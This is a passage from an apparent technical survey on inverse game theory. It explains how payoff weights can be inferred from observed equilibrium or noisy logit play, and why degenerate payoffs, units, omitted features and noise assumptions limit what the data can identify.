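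One can picture an ice-cream cone that fits inside the fitting set and is as wide as possible. The incenter runs along its axis.

To compute it, let Δ be the features of the observed action minus the features of an alternative. The weights fit if θ·Δ ≥ 0 for every alternative, so every alternative contributes a flat wall to the fitting set. The sine of the angle between θ and such a wall is θ·Δ/(‖θ‖‖Δ‖). Making the smallest of these angles as large as possible is equivalent to the program

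minimize ‖θ‖ subject to θ·Δ ≥ ‖Δ‖ for every alternative.

Under this margin rule, the margin grows with the difference between the actions. For example, a driver's preference for the observed route must be stronger when the alternative is 30 minutes longer than when it is 3 minutes longer.

The argument for the incenter is that it tolerates errors in the data, which move the boundaries of the fitting set, better than any other choice of weights. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues contrast it with the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any other weights that fit. The circumcenter protects against the worst case for the true preferences, which seems closer to what most users want, but it is computationally intractable in general. The incenter may still be far from the true weights, which may lie anywhere in the fitting set.

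Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, extend the method to games in which players choose quantities or prices. They define equilibrium by the variational inequality, the same condition on small moves that Bertsimas and colleagues use. Since a continuous range contains infinitely many alternatives, they replace the exact program with a loss that measures the largest shortfall from the margin. The loss also covers players who are only approximately in equilibrium.

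The researchers tested the method on simulated data. In the price competition experiment, two firms set prices under changing economic conditions, and eight weights described demand. They drew 50 sets of weights at random and, for each set, computed 500 equilibria for training and 500 for testing. The second experiment had the same design, but with three firms that chose quantities. One version of the method also used prior knowledge about the payoffs, such as that a certain matrix of slopes is positive semidefinite. The table shows that version's average errors next to the lowest average among the alternatives, which included Bertsimas and colleagues' method and an arbitrary choice from the fitting set.

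| Experiment | Error in weights, incenter with prior knowledge | Error in weights, best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Price competition | 0.663 | 0.979 |
| Quantity competition | 0.562 | 1.089 |

The errors are distances between normalized weight vectors. If these have length 1, a distance of 0.663 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, so the estimates are better than the others but still far from the truth. Predictions also improved in the quantity competition, where the average distance between predicted and true equilibria was 1.245, against 3.203 for the best alternative. Some of the advantage comes from the prior knowledge, which the alternatives lacked. But the version without it also had lower errors than every alternative in both experiments, which is better evidence for the incenter loss itself.

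The third experiment used the Sioux Falls road network, which has 24 junctions and 76 road links, and varied how many people wanted to travel between junctions. Cui and colleagues could compare their method only with random weights, which it clearly beat, because Bertsimas and colleagues' method would have needed infinitely many constraints. Checking even two traffic levels per link would have meant 2⁷⁶ combinations.

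### Equilibria in the middle of a range

The theorem that turns the incenter into a convex program assumes that the fitting set has an interior. In games with continuous choices, this is often false. Consider a firm that can produce any amount x from 0 to 1 and whose profit is θ₁x − θ₂x²/2. An observer records an output of 0.5. The firm could have produced a little more or a little less, so the slope of its profit must be zero there:

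θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ = 0.

The weights that fit lie on a line in the plane of θ₁ and θ₂, so weights that don't fit are arbitrarily close to every point on it. The angle to the nearest of them is therefore zero everywhere on the line, and all its points are equally "central". The exact program has no solution because it requires profit to fall by at least the margin whether the firm produces more or less, and a slope can make profit fall in only one of those directions. A nonzero slope can fit only if the firm produces 0 or 1, where it can move in only one direction.

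A player who randomizes has the same problem, since the probability of heads is a continuous choice and 1/2 is in the middle of its range. So do traffic equilibria, in which all the routes people use between two places take equally long. When the data come from equilibria like these, the exact incenter doesn't exist, so the experiments are evidence about the loss with shortfalls.

The loss always has a minimum, but even with perfect data it can be in the wrong place. In the example with one firm, let s be the slope of profit at the observed output and n the length of the list of numbers that multiply the weights in that slope, here (1, −0.5). The loss is the largest value of

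s · t + n|t|

over all the changes t that the firm could make to its output. At an output of 0.5, t ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and the loss is 0.5(|s| + n). It is smallest at s = 0, which is correct. But zero weights also have s = 0, so a penalty on size selects them.

At an output of 0.4, the firm can raise its output by more than it can lower it. The loss is the larger of 0.6(n + s) and 0.4(n − s), and is smallest at s = −0.2n, where both equal 0.48n. Weights that fit the data exactly have s = 0 and a loss of 0.6n. The method therefore assigns a lower loss to weights under which the firm should have produced less, even though other weights explain its output perfectly. Such errors may partly cancel over hundreds of observations, and further restrictions can exclude zero weights. For the price competition, for example, Cui and colleagues set the effect of each firm's price on the other's demand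 to 1.

### The centre depends on the units

Even when the fitting set has an interior, its centre depends on how the observer measures the features. Suppose a driver paid $1 to save 12 minutes and later refused to pay $10 to save 10 minutes. The driver then values an hour at between $5 and $60. With one weight for time and one for money, the fitting set is a wedge, and the incenter is the line that bisects it.

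If the observer measures time in minutes, this line corresponds to $27.83 an hour. If the observer measures it in hours, the answer is $9.31. The limits of $5 and $60 are the same in both cases, but changing the units stretches the wedge along one axis, which changes the angles. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also propose a variant that replaces the round cone inside the fitting set with an elliptical one. With only two weights, it selects the same line as the incenter, so its answer also depends on the units.

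In this example, a margin of 1 for both choices gives $30 an hour in either unit, but the answer now depends on how much was at stake. If the driver had refused to pay $20 to save 20 minutes, the upper limit would still be $60 an hour, but the margin rule would give $39.38. The incenter would not change, because it divides each gain by the size of the difference between the options. That division also makes the incenter depend on the units.

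## Restricting payoffs to known features or a known kind of game

Scale rules, zero-point rules and margins assume little about what players care about, so they still allow some payoffs that fit almost any joint play. The observer often knows more. Drivers choosing a route presumably care about time and fuel, and in chess one player's win is the other's loss. Restricting payoffs to match this knowledge helps only if none of the permitted payoffs are degenerate, which the observer can check before seeing any play.

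### Which weights are degenerate

With features, a player's payoff is a weighted sum,

uᵢ(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + … + w_d φ_d(a),

where φₖ(a) is the amount of feature k in outcome a and wₖ is its unknown weight. When player i plays x instead of y and the others play a₋ᵢ, the features change by

Δ = φ(x, a₋ᵢ) − φ(y, a₋ᵢ)

and the payoff changes by w · Δ. The degenerate weights are therefore those with w · Δ = 0 for every pair of actions and every a₋ᵢ. If these changes span the weight space, meaning that d of them are linearly independent, only zero weights are degenerate.

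Suppose two drivers go to work every morning, each by the highway or the back road. The table shows what a trip takes.

| Driver's route | Other driver's route | Minutes | Litres of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Highway | 30 | 3 |
| Highway | Back road | 20 | 3 |
| Back road | Highway | 25 | 2 |
| Back road | Back road | 35 | 2 |

Let t be the cost of a minute to the driver and f the cost of a litre, so the payoff is −(t · minutes + f · litres). Compared with the back road, the highway always burns an extra litre. It takes 5 minutes longer if the other driver is on the highway and 15 minutes less if the other driver is on the back road. Degenerate weights must satisfy

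5t + f = 0 and −15t + f = 0,

and the only solution is t = f = 0. No other weights on time and fuel produce a constant or opponent-only payoff. But zero weights still fit any play, and doubling both weights still changes nothing, so the observer also needs a scale rule.

This fails when one feature always changes in proportion to another. Suppose that both cars burn a tenth of a litre per minute on either road. The two conditions then both become f = −10t. A driver with f = 10 and t = −1 dislikes burning fuel but enjoys driving, and these cancel out to give every trip a payoff of zero. If starting the engine burns another half litre, every trip has a payoff of −5. Neither time nor fuel is a trivial feature by itself, and fixing the length of the weight vector doesn't exclude this driver. Requiring both weights to be non-negative excludes this driver, but the observer still can't distinguish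 a driver who cares only about time (t = 1, f = 0) from one who cares only about fuel (t = 0, f = 10). Those two drivers make the same choices unless fuel use per minute differs between the roads.

Even when time and fuel don't move together, they restrict payoffs little in such a small game. Only two payoff differences matter to each driver, one for each route the other might take, and any pair of differences can be produced by some choice of t and f. If the weights can have either sign, the features exclude only payoffs that depend solely on the other driver's route. With seven drivers and four routes, two weights would replace 12,288 independent differences, which is a much stronger assumption.

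### Who affects whom, and how

Kuleshov and Schrijvers restrict payoffs through the structure of the game. In their "succinct" games, a player's payoff might depend only on certain neighbours, or only on how many others use the same road. This helps with degenerate payoffs much more in some games than in others. The table counts the degenerate payoffs for one of the seven drivers, treating the four routes as separate roads.

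| Assumption about a driver's payoff | Weights | Degenerate dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Only two neighbours affect it | 64 | 16 |
| It is a sum of games with each other driver | 96 | 39 |
| It depends on the road and its number of users | 28 | 1 |
| Users of a road split a fixed cost equally | 4 | 0 |

If only two neighbours affect a driver, the table is much smaller, but a quarter of it is still degenerate because the driver may care what the neighbours do regardless of what the driver does.

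When the payoff is a sum of two-player games, 39 of the weights' dimensions, more than a quarter, are degenerate. Of these, 19 are opponent-only payoffs. The other 20 arise because the same total payoff can be divided among the two-player games in many ways. For instance, an observer can record a driver's liking for the highway in the game with driver 2 or in the game with driver 3.

Suppose the delays in a congestion game are degenerate. A driver who is alone on road A must then be indifferent to switching to road B, however many of the other six drivers are already on B. Every delay on B therefore equals a lone driver's delay on A. The same argument with the roads swapped applies to A, so all delays are equal, and only constant delays are degenerate. This holds because drivers in a congestion game affect one another only by sharing a road, so the model excludes a driver who simply likes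 other people to take the highway.

Cost sharing, as in Kuleshov and Schrijvers' network design games, also rules out constant payoffs. If two users split the fixed cost of a road, each pays half of what one user would pay alone, so a user's share can't be the same in both cases unless the road is free.

An observer can also require players to share weights. In a scheduling game, players assign jobs to machines, and each player's payoff is the negative of the total running time of all the jobs on their machine. The running times are shared weights because a job takes equally long for everyone who waits for it. Shared weights put all players' payoffs on one scale and let the observer learn about players who have no choices. For example, the route of a driver who has only one way to work doesn't show how much that driver values time. The observer can assume that the driver values time as the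 others do, but this is a stronger assumption than equal running times.

Finally, the same weights can apply to several observed games. Kuleshov and Schrijvers imagine drivers on a network where some roads are closed on certain days. Each day's play adds inequalities that the same unknown delays must satisfy. If the drivers' preferences stay the same, this helps distinguish between possible motives, as an example below shows.

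### Zero-sum and common-payoff games

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that u₂ = −u₁, and common-payoff if both players always get the same payoff, so that u₂ = u₁. In both kinds of game, only constant payoffs are degenerate.

To see why, suppose the payoffs rationalize every joint play. Player 1's own action then never changes u₁, so u₁ depends only on a₂. Likewise, u₂ depends only on a₁. But u₁ equals u₂ or −u₂, so u₁ also depends only on a₁. Since u₁ doesn't change with a₁ or with a₂, it is constant, and so is u₂.

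| Assumption about an n × n game | Free numbers | Degenerate dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2n² | 2n |
| Symmetric | n² | n |
| Zero-sum | n² | 1 |
| Common payoff | n² | 1 |

Barbara and colleagues mention symmetry and potential-game structure as restrictions that an observer could add after finding all the payoffs that fit. In a symmetric game, the players have the same payoff table with their roles exchanged, so if each player's payoff depends only on the opponent's action, one function describes both payoffs. Requiring a potential game excludes no degenerate payoffs, because any game in which no player's action affects their own payoff is a potential game with a constant potential function.

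Common payoffs also fix the zero point, apart from a constant. At the crossing, p = 2 and q = 1 imply that both drivers get 0 for a crash, 2 if exactly one of them goes and 1 if both stop. The expected payoff is 1.8 with the light and 1.33 without it, so the light is worth 0.47 to each driver. Earlier, different zero points gave values from −0.27 to 0.60 for the same p and q. However, the observer has learned nothing new from the drivers' behaviour, and the value of 0.47 depends on the assumption that they want the same thing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, that assumption would wrongly imply that mutual defection is the best outcome for both players.

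Zero-sum payoffs can't explain the crossing unless they are constant. If the drivers have separate values p₁, q₁, p₂ and q₂, these four numbers add up to zero in a zero-sum game, because the payoff from each outcome is added once and subtracted once. The recorded play requires all four to be at least zero, so they must all be zero.

When the equilibrium is known, we can find the zero-sum payoffs that fit it by taking all the payoffs that fit and keeping those with u₂ = −u₁. Barbara and colleagues warn that this can fail when the set of payoffs is estimated from a finite record, because the estimated set may miss much of the true zero-sum set or contain no zero-sum games at all. They therefore estimate the general and zero-sum sets separately.

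Excluding degenerate payoffs also doesn't guarantee that only one payoff fits the play. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in zero-sum games with known features and noisy players, the play determines the feature weights if and only if the changes in features from switching actions, averaged over the opponent's actual play, span the weight space. Players with m and n actions provide at most m + n − 2 independent averages. With four actions each, they provide at most six equations, but an unrestricted zero-sum payoff table has 15 dimensions besides the constant, so at least nine remain undetermined. More observations of the same equilibrium make these equations more accurate but don't add new ones.

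### Play that no longer fits

Kuleshov and Schrijvers propose testing a model by looking for payoffs that fit the observed play. This test is weak if the payoff tables can take any values, but a model can fail it if the payoffs are restricted and zero weights don't count as a fit.

A player with m actions has m(m − 1) obedience gains, all linear in the d feature weights. If d is at least m(m − 1), some non-zero weights fit any single record. When the gains are linearly independent, some weights make them all equal to 1, and when they aren't, some non-zero weights make them all zero. For example, a driver with two routes has two gains, so a model with two features and weights of unrestricted sign can fit any single record. A driver with four routes has twelve gains, and the same two features might not fit.

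Restricting the signs makes the test stronger. Suppose each driver in the route game independently takes the highway with probability h. The highway then takes 20 + 10h minutes on average and the back road 35 − 10h. Drivers who use both roads must be indifferent between them, which requires

f = (15 − 20h)t.

If h = 0.5, the driver minds burning a litre of fuel as much as losing 5 minutes. If h = 0.9, a litre is equivalent to −3 minutes, so the only non-negative weights that fit are zero. An observer who assumes that drivers dislike losing time and burning fuel can therefore reject any h above 0.75.

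*Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2012) builds a similar idea into the definition of an acceptable game. Let π be the fraction of all combinations of actions that are equilibria without randomizing, and q̂ the probability that the players' observed actions form such an equilibrium. The paper allows only games with

0 < π < q̂ < 1.

At the crossing, if p and q are positive, two of the four combinations are equilibria, so π = 0.5. These two make up 80% of the record, which is more than π, so the condition holds. If the drivers are indifferent, every combination is an equilibrium, so π = 1. The condition excludes such degenerate payoffs because no share of the record can exceed 1. It also excludes matching pennies, where π = 0, and it would treat the 20% of cases in which both drivers see red as noise.

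These restrictions still don't single out one acceptable game. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2017) cites a result by Honorio and Ortiz to explain that joint actions alone can't generally reveal the true game. It therefore tries to recover only the set of pure-strategy equilibria, which games with different weights can share.

### A motive left out

If the features omit something that players care about, the estimates may attribute it to another feature. Suppose the drivers in the route game find the highway stressful. With the cost of a minute set to 1, a litre of fuel costs them 2 and the stress of a highway trip costs 3. They are indifferent between the roads when

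20h − 15 + 2 + 3 = 0,

so h = 0.5. An observer who considers only time and fuel concludes that a litre costs 5. The model fits perfectly, and nothing in the record suggests that a motive is missing.

The mistake matters once the drivers switch to electric cars. Because these cars burn no fuel, the observer expects the extra cost of the highway to disappear and predicts h = 0.75. But the stress is still there, so the true h is 0.6.

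Suppose instead that the drivers enjoy the highway, and that this is worth 6 minutes a trip. Then 20h − 15 + 2 − 6 = 0, so h = 0.95. The highway takes 29.5 minutes on average and the back road 25.5, yet drivers nearly always choose the highway, which also burns an extra litre of fuel. If the weights can be negative, the observer infers that the drivers like burning fuel. If the weights cannot be negative, only zero weights fit, and the drivers look irrational or indifferent. The same problem would arise with the earlier friends who feel guilty about betrayal, if their guilt were strong enough to keep them loyal. Betrayal always pays one more, so an observer who ignored guilt would infer that they dislike money.

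Adding a feature for "took the highway" doesn't solve the problem if this record is all we have. The highway always burns one extra litre, so the new feature and fuel move together, and every split of the total penalty of 5 between fuel and stress fits equally well. The payoffs would even be degenerate for a driver who doesn't care about time and likes burning a litre of fuel exactly as much as they dislike the highway. The record from the electric cars lets us separate fuel from stress. With h = 0.6, the penalty for stress must be 3, which leaves 2 for the litre of fuel. This works only if the same preferences apply to both records. If people who enjoy the highway are more likely to buy electric cars, the estimate will be wrong again.

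The observer can add features for whatever the drivers might care about, but each addition makes the model easier to fit. With enough features, the observer can again set every entry of the payoff table freely.

### Payoffs that hold up against new opponents

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether recovered payoffs still work when a player meets different opponents. Their general method treats each player as a single decision-maker and holds the other players' observed play fixed. It excludes zero payoffs by requiring any strategy that is optimal under the recovered payoffs to do about as well as the player's observed strategy under every payoff function the observer considers possible.

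Assuming that payoffs depend only on a player's own action and fixing their overall size isn't enough to recover the game. The researchers tried this on Chicken, in which two drivers on a collision course either swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets a small reward, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. In the observed play, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight. The method gave driver 1 a payoff of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and driver 2 a payoff of 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving.

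These payoffs aren't degenerate and they explain the recorded play perfectly, but they don't account for a crash. Fu and colleagues point out that they describe a cooperative game, while the true game is one of conflict. If two drivers like driver 2 met, both would go straight.

The paper proposes "player-agnostic rationality" as a measure of how well recovered payoffs capture a game. For every way the others might play, the difference between the best payoff a player could get under the recovered payoffs and the best under the true payoffs must be smaller than some ε.

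The idea is sensible, but the formula compares the wrong quantities. Adding 10 to a player's payoff whenever the opponent goes straight would fail the test, even though it changes nobody's choices. Swapping a player's payoffs for swerving and going straight would reverse the player's choice, yet it would pass with a difference of zero because the best available payoff stays the same. A better measure would be the true payoff a player loses by following the recovered payoffs against each opponent.

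Fu and colleagues suggest that an observer could either watch the same player against many different opponents or restrict the payoffs until each equilibrium corresponds to only one set of parameters. They test the second remedy on auctions, where economists had already shown that, under mild assumptions, equilibrium bids reveal how much bidders value an item. The winner's payoff is the item's value minus the price. Because the price term is known and measured in money, a bidder who values the item at zero would rather not pay than be indifferent to the outcome.

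In the simulation, four bidders had average values of 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0. The researchers estimated the first bidder's payoffs twice, once with a neural network that could represent many payoff functions and once by estimating only the bidder's average value. They then lowered the other three bidders' average values by 1 and had the first bidder play an equilibrium strategy based on each estimate. The table shows the first bidder's average earnings in first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid.

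| First bidder's strategy | Original auction | Against weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium under the true payoffs | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Equilibrium under the estimated value | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Equilibrium under the neural network's payoffs | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Strategy from the original auction | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Against weaker rivals, a strategy based on the single estimated value earned almost as much as one based on the true payoffs. A strategy based on the neural network's payoffs did no better than repeating the old strategy, which defeats much of the purpose of estimating payoffs. Fu and colleagues think this is probably because the network's payoffs explained the original equilibrium but were wrong elsewhere.

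The restriction had an advantage in this test because the simulated bidders did care only about value and price. A bidder who also hated losing to a particular rival would bid higher, and the model would overestimate that bidder's value. Bids chosen to maximize the recovered payoffs would then be too high once that rival had left.

### Features at a simulated crossing

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues describe the drivers in their traffic simulation by features computed from each car's speed and distance. Urgency is 1 divided by the time until the driver reaches the crossing, and time pressure is that time itself. Collision risk rises as the gap between the two arrival times shrinks. They also include baseline preferences for going or waiting.

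Each driver has eight weights, but only p and q matter in any one encounter, so at least six of the eight dimensions are degenerate there. Watching cars arrive at different speeds and distances can reduce that number, because p and q change while the weights stay the same.

The researchers assume that neither action is always worse than the other and that every payoff difference between a driver's own actions is non-zero. They take this assumption from earlier work because it allows a full description of the correlated equilibria in games of this size. Since neither p nor q can be zero, it also excludes all degenerate payoffs and drivers who don't mind waiting (q = 0). In their main method, they describe the equilibria using the signs of these differences and one ratio per driver (p/q in the notation used here), which doesn't depend on scale.

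The researchers first tested this method on an abstract game of Chicken in which the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one driver and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. The average error per weight fell from 0.133 with 500 observations to 0.084 with 2,000. Guessing 0.5 for every weight would have given an average error of 0.15, only slightly worse than the method's result with 500 observations.

They next drew choices at the simulated crossing from an equilibrium with known weights. One feature had a weight of 0.90 for one driver and 0.94 for the other, and no other weight exceeded 0.05. With 2,000 observations, the main method's average error was 0.017. An older method, which only requires the recorded frequencies to be consistent with a correlated equilibrium, had an error of 0.111. Giving the dominant feature a weight of 1 and all the others zero would have produced an error of 0.020, so the main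 method identified the dominant feature but recovered little information about the other weights.

When a signal recommended actions to the drivers and they obeyed, the main method predicted 86.4% of actions correctly and the older one 41.8%. In the last test, the simulated drivers decided without a signal, and neither method matched their behaviour well. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute this to the equilibrium assumption and use a model of noisy choice instead, which predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. A missing feature could have caused the same misfit, so the poor fit alone isn't enough to tell which assumption was wrong.

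## Assuming noisy choice in place of exact equilibrium

In an exact equilibrium, an indifferent player may do anything, so zero payoffs fit every record of play. If players choose with some noise, the observer can instead assume that an indifferent player takes every action equally often. Zero payoffs then explain only uniform play. This approach requires an assumption about the noise, and the recovered payoffs depend on that assumption.

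### Logit equilibrium

The most common model of this kind is logit equilibrium, the standard form of quantal response equilibrium. Let U(x) be the payoff that a player expects from action x, given how often the others take each of their actions. The player chooses x with probability

exp(U(x)/τ) / Σ exp(U(y)/τ),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions y. The temperature τ is positive and measures the noise. When it is close to zero, players almost always choose a best action, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. Each player's expectations are correct, so they allow for the others' noise too. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022) defines the equilibrium for any number of players and attributes the noise to random errors in how they perceive their costs.

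Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

U(x) − U(y) = τ ln(Pr(x)/Pr(y)).

For a known τ, this is linear in the payoffs, like an obedience gain, but it is an equation instead of an inequality. Any opponent-only payoffs make the left side zero, so the equation holds only if x and y are equally likely. The size of the payoffs also matters now. In exact equilibrium, p = 0.002, q = 0.001 explained play as well as Aumann's p = 2, q = 1, but with τ = 1 the smaller pair implies that drivers go almost exactly half the time.

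Noise doesn't fix the zero point, however, so the welfare questions from earlier remain open.

### The crossing without the light

Each driver at the crossing goes 40% of the time. If the drivers choose independently, going instead of stopping loses p with probability 0.4 and gains q with probability 0.6, so logit equilibrium requires

−0.4p + 0.6q = τ ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.405τ.

Zero payoffs don't satisfy the equation, because they make the left side zero and the right side is not. But the equation has two unknowns, so its solutions form a line. With τ = 1, the line includes (p, q) = (1.01, 0) and (2, 0.66).

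If the temperature τ is unknown, every pair with q < 2p/3 fits at some value of τ. Aumann's payoffs fit at τ = 0.49 and Roth's at τ = 97, so Roth's drivers care a great deal about crashes but are very erratic. A driver with p = 1 and q = −5, who hates going through an empty crossing, also fits. The payoffs p = q = 1 don't fit at any temperature, although they satisfy the original condition 0 ≤ q ≤ 2p.

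The two conditions differ because this model treats the drivers' choices as independent, while in the data they are correlated. The record contains no crashes, but if the drivers chose independently at these frequencies, the chance of 100 meetings without a crash would be about one in 37 million. The payoffs on the line fit each driver's frequencies but badly misdescribe the joint play. They also imply that a broken light would change nothing, since the model has no light.

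An observer who can see the light could apply the logit formula separately to green and red. Perfect obedience is then a problem, because no finite payoffs make a noisy driver go on green every single time. Suppose instead that drivers disobey green 1% of the time and red 2% of the time. A driver on green faces another driver who stops with probability 0.98. A driver on red faces one who goes with probability 2/3 · 0.99 + 1/3 · 0.02 = 2/3. The equations are

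0.98q − 0.02p = τ ln 99 and (2/3)p − (1/3)q = τ ln 49.

With τ = 1, the only solution is p = 8.27 and q = 4.86. Perfect obedience could not determine both payoffs, but the occasional mistakes do, because the rarity of a mistake indicates how much payoff a player loses by making it.

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) builds correlation into the equilibrium. It relaxes the obedience constraints, so players may forgo some gains, and then selects the joint play with maximum entropy that satisfies the relaxed constraints. Under zero payoffs, every joint play satisfies these constraints and uniform play has maximum entropy, so here too zero payoffs explain only uniform play.

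### What zero-sum play determines

A player with m actions provides only m − 1 independent logit equations. In the game with seven drivers and four routes, each driver has three equations for 12,288 independent payoff differences. Assuming noisy choice rules out indifference here but leaves nearly everything else about the payoffs undetermined, so most methods combine the assumption with features.

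Liao and colleagues do this for two-player zero-sum games, where payoffs are weighted sums of known features and τ is known. In each equation, the average change in features from switching actions, multiplied by the weights, equals τ times a log ratio of observed frequencies. The rank condition mentioned earlier requires these averages to span the weight space. The observer estimates the frequencies from the record and solves for the weights by least squares.

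A variant of matching pennies shows how noise helps. Suppose the matcher wins w₁ from the other player if both show heads, w₂ if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If the matcher shows heads with probability μ and the other player with probability ν, the equations are

νw₁ − (1 − ν)w₂ = τ ln(μ/(1 − μ)),

−μw₁ + (1 − μ)w₂ = τ ln(ν/(1 − ν)).

The two equations have a unique solution exactly when μ and ν differ. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and τ = 1, the matcher shows heads 52% of the time and the other player 36%, and an observer who knows τ can recover both stakes. At τ = 0.1 the frequencies are about 36% and 31%. As the noise vanishes, both approach one third, the Nash equilibrium. The two equations then contain the same information and determine only the ratio of w₁ to w₂, so more rational players reveal less about their payoffs.

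When the rank condition fails, the set of weights that fit is unbounded. Liao and colleagues therefore bound the length of the weight vector and estimate the whole set within that bound. Their estimate includes all weights that satisfy the equations within some tolerance, which shrinks as observations accumulate. With a suitable tolerance, the distance between the estimated and true sets falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Unlike the cone of weights that fit exact equilibrium, the true set doesn't contain zero unless play is uniform.

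When an action is rare, these estimates are sensitive to small changes in the counts. If a player with two actions takes one of them twice in 1,000 rounds instead of once, its estimated payoff relative to the other rises by about 0.69τ. Going from half the rounds to two-thirds would raise it by the same amount. The tolerance that Liao and colleagues derive therefore grows as the rarest action becomes rarer.

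For users who want a single answer, the conference version by Liao and colleagues selects the shortest weight vector that satisfies the equations, to avoid large and unstable weights. This is a reasonable way to limit errors, but it has nothing to do with what the players want. For the crossing with τ = 1, the shortest pair on the line of solutions is p = 0.31, q = −0.47, which describes drivers who would rather wait at an empty crossing than go.

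### Scale returns as temperature

Because the logit formula contains only the ratio of payoffs to temperature, multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. Careful players with little at stake therefore behave like careless players with a lot at stake. Unlike in exact equilibrium, the size of the payoffs relative to the noise affects behaviour, but the observer can't separate payoff size from noise level.

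Separating the payoff scale from τ matters when a known amount is added to or subtracted from the payoffs. Aumann's drivers with τ = 0.49 go 40% of the time, and so do drivers with p = 20, q = 10 and τ = 4.9. Suppose payoffs are in dollars and the city charges 50 cents for going. If both drivers in each pair continue to behave alike, the first pair will go 30% of the time and the second 39%. Their response to the charge would reveal the scale, as it did without noise.

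Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If drivers become more consistent after a year, they may care more about crashes or just make fewer mistakes. Choice frequencies can't distinguish these explanations.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the weights and τ together in the zero-sum setting of Liao and colleagues. They fix the length of the weight vector, as some researchers do in exact-equilibrium models, and prove that play then determines both the weights and τ if and only if the rank condition holds and play is not uniform. Matching pennies with equal stakes violates both conditions. Its players show heads half the time at any temperature and for stakes of any size, including zero.

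Their estimator first solves the equations by least squares as if τ were 1. This solution equals the weights divided by the true τ. The estimator then sets τ to the assumed length divided by the length of this solution, and multiplies the solution by τ. In the variant of matching pennies above, least squares gives (2, 1), with length 2.24. An observer who assumes a length of 1 gets τ = 0.45 and stakes of 0.89 and 0.45. One who assumes a length of 5 gets τ = 2.24 and stakes of 4.47 and 2.24. In both cases the first stake is twice the second.

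Virk and colleagues simulated the effect of assuming the wrong length for the weight vector in games with 20 actions per player and eight features. The true weights had length 5 and τ was 2. The assumed length ranged from 0.1 to 10 times the true length. The error in the direction of the weights stayed low throughout, while the estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed length. So the relative importance of the features can be recovered under a wrong scale rule, but the size of the payoffs and the amount of noise cannot.

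In another simulation, they compared their method with least squares at a fixed temperature. The games had ten actions per player and five features. The true weights had length 1, τ was again 2, and each record contained 10,000 observations.

| Temperature in the estimate | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the length set to 1 | 0.124 |
| Set to 2, the true value | 0.140 |
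| Set to 1 | 0.503 |
| Set to 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors come mostly from rescaling the weights. Halving the assumed temperature halves the estimated weights, which gives an error of 0.5 for a true weight vector of length 1, and doubling it gives an error of 1. Virk and colleagues conclude that their method does about as well as one that knows the temperature. But their method was given the true length of the weights, which an observer of real players is no more likely to know than the temperature.

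### If the noise is free, any play fits any payoffs

Logit is a special case of quantal response equilibrium. In the general form, a random term with mean zero is added to each action's expected payoff, and the player takes the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows if these terms are independent and all have the same extreme value distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that in the general form, for any payoffs and any independent play in which every action has positive probability, some noise makes that play an equilibrium.

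Suppose a completely indifferent driver, with p = q = 0, goes 40% of the time. Noise can explain this if it adds 3 to the payoff from going with probability 0.4 and −2 with probability 0.6, and adds nothing to the payoff from stopping. The noise averages 0.4 · 3 − 0.6 · 2 = 0, and the driver goes exactly when it is 3. Zero payoffs therefore fit again, with the noise alone determining the driver's choices. The same noise also fits Aumann's payoffs, under which going is worse by only 0.2 on average. Noise 20 times as large fits Roth's.

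This noise treats going and stopping differently, but Haile and colleagues show that giving every action the same distribution doesn't help if the additions can depend on each other. Suppose the addition to stopping is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the addition to going is 1.2 higher, or 0.8 lower if that would exceed 1. Both additions then have the same distribution, but going has the higher one only 40% of the time, so the indifferent driver again goes 40% of the time.

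Under either of these weak restrictions on the noise, an observer can therefore learn nothing about unknown payoffs from play in a single game, however long the record. Haile and colleagues consider this unimportant for most laboratory experiments, because experimenters know the payoffs they set. In an inverse problem the observer is trying to infer the payoffs, so the result applies in full.

### Restrictions on the noise

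One way to rule out such constructions is to restrict how players respond to payoffs, without naming a distribution. In reply to an earlier draft by Haile and colleagues, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed four conditions:

- every action has positive probability;
- probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs;
- raising the expected payoff of one action, with the others unchanged, makes it more likely;
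- players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

Together, the second and fourth conditions rule out indifference. If an action is more likely than the alternative whenever it is slightly better and less likely whenever it is slightly worse, smoothness requires the two to be equally likely when their payoffs are equal. A driver who goes 40% of the time must therefore expect less from going than from stopping, so q < 2p/3. Logit equilibrium with an unknown temperature implies the same inequality, so the logit formula adds information at the crossing only if the observer also knows τ.

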